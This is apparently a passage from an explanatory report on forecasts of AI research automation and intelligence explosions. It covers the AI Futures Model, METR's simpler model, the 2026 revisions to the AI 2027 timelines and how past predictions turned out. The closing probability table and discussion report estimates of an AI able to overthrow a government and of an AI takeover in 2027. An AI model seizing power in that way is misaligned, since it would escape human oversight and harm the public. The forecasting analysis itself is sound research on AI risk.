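A loop can also pass the test for a while and then fail it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute that process needs, the total falls only by half. Some methods also have a ceiling. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, improvements can at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Measurements taken during the spurt would show a loop strong enough to sustain itself, and growth would slow only later.

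The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company first has to train, test and deploy a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time" for the length of one full cycle of improvement, and proves that software can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the accelerating case above, the twentieth doubling would take less than two weeks. If each new model still needed two months of training, software would have to improve more than sixteenfold per generation to match that pace.

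Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, because each generation could improve software efficiency by more than the last, for example by doubling it, then tripling it, then quadrupling it. But the 46-month limit in the worked case comes from leaving out the delay between generations. The paper also notes that equations of this kind mostly describe AI labour becoming cheaper, not more intelligent. If each copy also becomes a better researcher, doubling software efficiency more than doubles AI's research labour. With experiment chips fixed and a return of 1.2, the loop would then sustain itself if each doubling of software efficiency raised that labour at least 3.2-fold.

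## Forecasting models and the record of forecasters

To get dates from the feedback equation, forecasters must estimate how good AI is at research today, how fast it is improving and how good it has to become. The most detailed attempt to do this is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, eight months after its scenario *AI 2027*. The project's forecasters, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, each enter their own estimates. The model runs many simulations with values drawn from those estimates, and each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever they think it leaves out. The group admits that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

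### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from projections of a leading developer's chips and staff and estimates how much AI automates and speeds up the developer's software research. It has three stages: automating coding, automating research judgement, and the intelligence explosion.

The coding stage ends with the **Automated Coder**, AI so good at coding that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. In the model, this AI, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. The December version estimated its arrival date by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon that each forecaster guessed an Automated Coder would need. The trend could slow if growth in chips or staff slowed, or speed up if AI accelerated research or each doubling of the horizon was easier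 than the last.

The next stage concerns what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters more once chips are scarce, while faster coding only gets experiments running sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland both guess that the best human researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median one. The stage ends with the **Superhuman AI Researcher**, AI that a developer would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

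After that, AI improves itself, and the model tracks two further milestones: an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI), and superintelligence. An AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The speed of this stage depends mainly on whether better research taste finds improvements faster than ideas get harder to find. In the December version, with Lifland's median values and taste as the only thing improving, it didn't quite do so, and each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last. The doublings did get faster in 38% of simulations.

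Even without that loop, a growing supply of chips can keep takeoff fairly quick. Superintelligence followed an Automated Coder within a year in 26% of Lifland's December simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates because so few people had worked on the problem.

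### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours building a version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

growth rate of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(−*β*)

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(ln(*CS*) − ln *E*)))

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so their labour counts for 1/(1 − *f*) times as much, or twice as much at 50% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%. *f* follows the same S-shaped curve as a benchmark score, with effective compute (*C* × *S*) in place of ability. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly *f* rises around that point.

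A hand calculation comes close to the model's answer. Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The middle of that range is 5.1 units below 99% on the curve's log-odds scale, and with a middle value for *v*, each unit takes 17 times as much effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, each unit takes 1.1 years, and *f* reaches 99% in September 2031. The full model also includes slower compute growth after 2029, ideas becoming harder to find, and automation speeding up research. Its median for 99% automation is mid- to late 2032.

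Kwa's model makes three deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates all of the work, time horizons never grow faster than exponentially, and tasks can't substitute for one another, so the slowest human task delays the rest. The model also doesn't represent research taste separately, so it can't produce the burst of progress that follows a Superhuman AI Researcher in the AI Futures Model. It is less conservative in letting labour and compute replace each other more easily than the AI Futures Project does.

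The assumption about time horizons affects the forecasts most. Kwa found that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier each successive doubling of the horizon gets, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the simple model, the date depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more work. The split between labour and compute hardly matters, because both are growing quickly. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

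The two models gave fairly similar forecasts when Kwa published. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The gap has since widened because the AI Futures Project has kept adding new data to its model. Newer data would shift Kwa's model too. In that model, an uplift of 5, roughly what a doubled pace at Anthropic would require, corresponds to 80% automation. Starting from 80% in October 2026, automation would reach 99% in spring 2030 at the old rate, or around the start of 2028 at the rate implied by going from 37.5% to 80% in nine months.

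### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors said this was somewhat faster than their median forecasts. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030.

The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder in later updates.

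| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December shift to later dates came mostly from changes to the model and its inputs rather than from events. With Lifland's median values, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the old model. About two of those years came from giving early automation a smaller effect. The old model had implicitly assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would double software progress forever, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added a year, and counting the chips that experiments need added another. Revised estimates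 accounted for the rest.

#### April: faster time horizons

By April, the forecasts had moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite METR's revised time horizons and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

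The shorter doubling time changed the forecast much more than the lower requirement did. Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour in February 2026 and grew exponentially. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, it would reach three working years in November 2031. A doubling time of 4 months brings that date forward by 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year brings it forward by only another six. Kokotajlo's actual median was earlier than these dates because growth can speed up in the model. A year and a half of the forecast therefore depended on how someone estimated the slope from a few recent data points.

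#### August: uplift and revenue

In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The group added two other ways to forecast the milestone, coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

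The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and would take 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

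| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |

Anthropic's staff reported the figure of 4 in April, and 1.04 is the lowest figure Kokotajlo takes from METR's troubled follow-up trial. The growth rate came from the same Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The date depends much less on the finishing line than on the present level of uplift, which someone could in principle measure now. This is an advantage over time horizons, though the measurements don't yet exist.

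For the revenue method, the group noted that a leading developer's revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and extended that relationship to the revenue they expected at the milestone. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found striking. But the same person chose the inputs to all three, and the group concedes that existing views may have influenced those choices. Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing uplift values. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had found it.

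In August the group also made a change that slows the predicted takeoff. Earlier versions let software improvements take effect at once, but in the new one the developer must train a model before benefiting from them. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government halt or a voluntary pause wouldn't count against them.

#### November: the METR report

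In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR reported the doubled pace at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The update also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's report was the largest of several influences on the new forecasts.

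The group's reasoning starts from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 2 and would have been 1.2 without AI, then AI multiplies it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast in August, had put the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more in November at less than 4%. The group then tried several quick methods of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

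| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a factor of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| AI's share of research at Anthropic keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift grows exponentially | mid-2028 |

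The filtered model gives a later date if the simulations must also match a factor of 1.2 in May, because runs that pass through both points tend to grow more slowly. Most of the other methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it from staff reports that are probably too high.

### How far should one report move a forecast?

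Forecasters who use all the evidence in each forecast shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. All three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier, which might suggest that the group kept underreacting to new evidence. But three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so this is weak evidence.

The median dates swing partly because the forecasts spread their probability over many years. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Between the first two dates, his forecast assigns an average of 1.3 percentage points to each month, so moving ten points of probability can shift the median by about eight months. News reports usually quote the median, which makes a modest change in the forecast look dramatic.

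The November change was substantial, even in probabilities. Spreading Lifland's 40 points evenly gives about an 18% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder, should be lower. Going from 18% to just over 50% requires evidence about 4.6 times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. METR's report could be evidence that strong. But a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would also have produced much of what METR measured, and such a gain would be quite likely even if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027.

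A forecaster should also weigh the estimate of 1.7 against their earlier beliefs. Suppose someone's median for AI's effect had been 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives a factor between 1.2 and 2.1. If this is an 80% range, combining it with the earlier belief on a logarithmic scale gives a new estimate of about 1.4. Someone whose earlier belief was twice as spread out would arrive at about 1.6. Instead, keeping only the model's simulations that reach 1.7 treats a noisy measurement as exact, which partly explains the early date of February 2027.

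The counterargument is that the earlier belief came from a model that had given the observed result a chance below 4%. That is a good reason to doubt the model's inputs, and the group looked for mistakes in them without reaching firm conclusions. Keeping the same model and discarding more than 96% of its simulations is an awkward response, because whatever made it wrong about 2026 may also affect its predictions for 2027. The simpler extrapolations don't share that fault, so their dates in the second half of 2027 or 2028 are more credible than the February date.

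Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different criticism of the group in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks the change was in the right direction, but that people should have made much of the change months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving. He asks whether forecasters are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph". He gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also warns that even careful forecasts will be unstable, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates produce very large differences in dates.

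### How earlier predictions turned out

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the rate of change in each measure with the scenario's and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

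| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| A developer valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench Verified score was at 72% when the group made its prediction, and it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Compute grew roughly as predicted. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the chart the group originally published, but that chart contained an error. Against the correct curve, the figure is 104%. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58% to 66%.

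At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that the scenario, which ran about one and a half times as fast as reality in its ordinary early phase, will be too fast by the same proportion once AI does the research. The 2025 results hardly test that later phase, which contains nearly everything in dispute about takeoff.

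In August, the group estimated that AI's effect on research was well behind the scenario, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Three months later, it concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI research probably did speed up during 2026, but such a large reversal also shows how poorly anyone had been measuring AI's effect on it.

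#### Predictions for 2026

Cotra's January forecast seemed too low within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that her median prediction was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model measured at that point could do five-hour tasks about half the time. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra distrusted the exact number, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

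Later evidence suggests that Cotra's January range may have been reasonable and her March correction too strong. In November, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, which matches Cotra's original 80th percentile and is well below her revised figure. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

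Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of AI's effect on research also look low now. The August update cites a private estimate of his that AI had made research labour 1.7 times as fast. By his own formula, with software supplying two thirds of progress, that would speed up overall progress about 1.2-fold. The group read METR's report as showing that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. In April, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's view that the figure was very unlikely to be true. His median for an Automated Coder was four years away, and he said that believing the fourfold figure would cut it to about 1.3 years. Saying so in advance was useful because readers can now check whether he changes his forecast by that much.

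Greenblatt also underestimated how much better AI would do on software tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on these tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected a factor of about 4. This led him to expect faster progress in 2026. The year before, he had seen no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years.

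Larger groups have made similar mistakes. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's earlier work found that experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

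In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means a doubling about every seven months, the old long-run rate. The experts gave even odds of the horizon reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. If the recent four-month doubling time had continued, the horizon would have passed eight hours in early 2027. The median expert was therefore predicting a sharp slowdown as well as an end to the recent acceleration.

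Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Respondents to an AI Digest survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project judges that group about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A fixed correction for pessimism would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others. Forecasters also choose to write about surprises more often than about predictions that came out roughly as expected, which makes their record look worse than it is.

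### Current probabilities

Only one of these surveys asked directly about a research speed-up. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

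The two groups' medians moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18%, when participants were asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. Supposing that AI had beaten people on METR's day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that. The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of the world's energy use in a year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap, partly because superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back the effects. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

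The answer to the threefold question depends on whether Anthropic's acceleration is a one-time jump or continues. If a developer's pace were twice the old one at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the next two years would bring four years of progress, short of the six required. If the pace then grew by 50% a year, they would bring 6.2. The answer depends just as much on the baseline. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with the period from March 2024, when the public index had already sped up. Compared with the slower years before that, today's pace might already be close to threefold.

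The most recent forecasts all come from after METR's November report, but they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any expert, before 2029 | above 50% |
| Ege Erdil | The same | about 20% |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |
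| Paul Christiano | AI takeover in 2027 | about 10% |

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast in which Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI can keep making research progress for many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that it can, and he gave it a 10–20% chance over three years. His median for AI automating all work is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects much faster progress afterwards. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear fairly quickly.

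Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast of 1 in 3 in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, assumes that nobody slows down. The lower figure in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is for AI actually taking over. The two numbers don't conflict, because an AI could be able to overthrow a government and never try.

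What happens by the end of 2027 will test Kokotajlo's view more than Erdil's. Suppose full automation of AI research in 2027 has a 55% chance under Kokotajlo's view and a 5% chance under Erdil's. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would raise the probability of Kokotajlo's from 50% to 92% if automation happened that year, but lower it only to 32% if it didn't, because there was a 45% chance of no automation even under his view. Erdil's narrower predictions for 2027 are easier to check. By then he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
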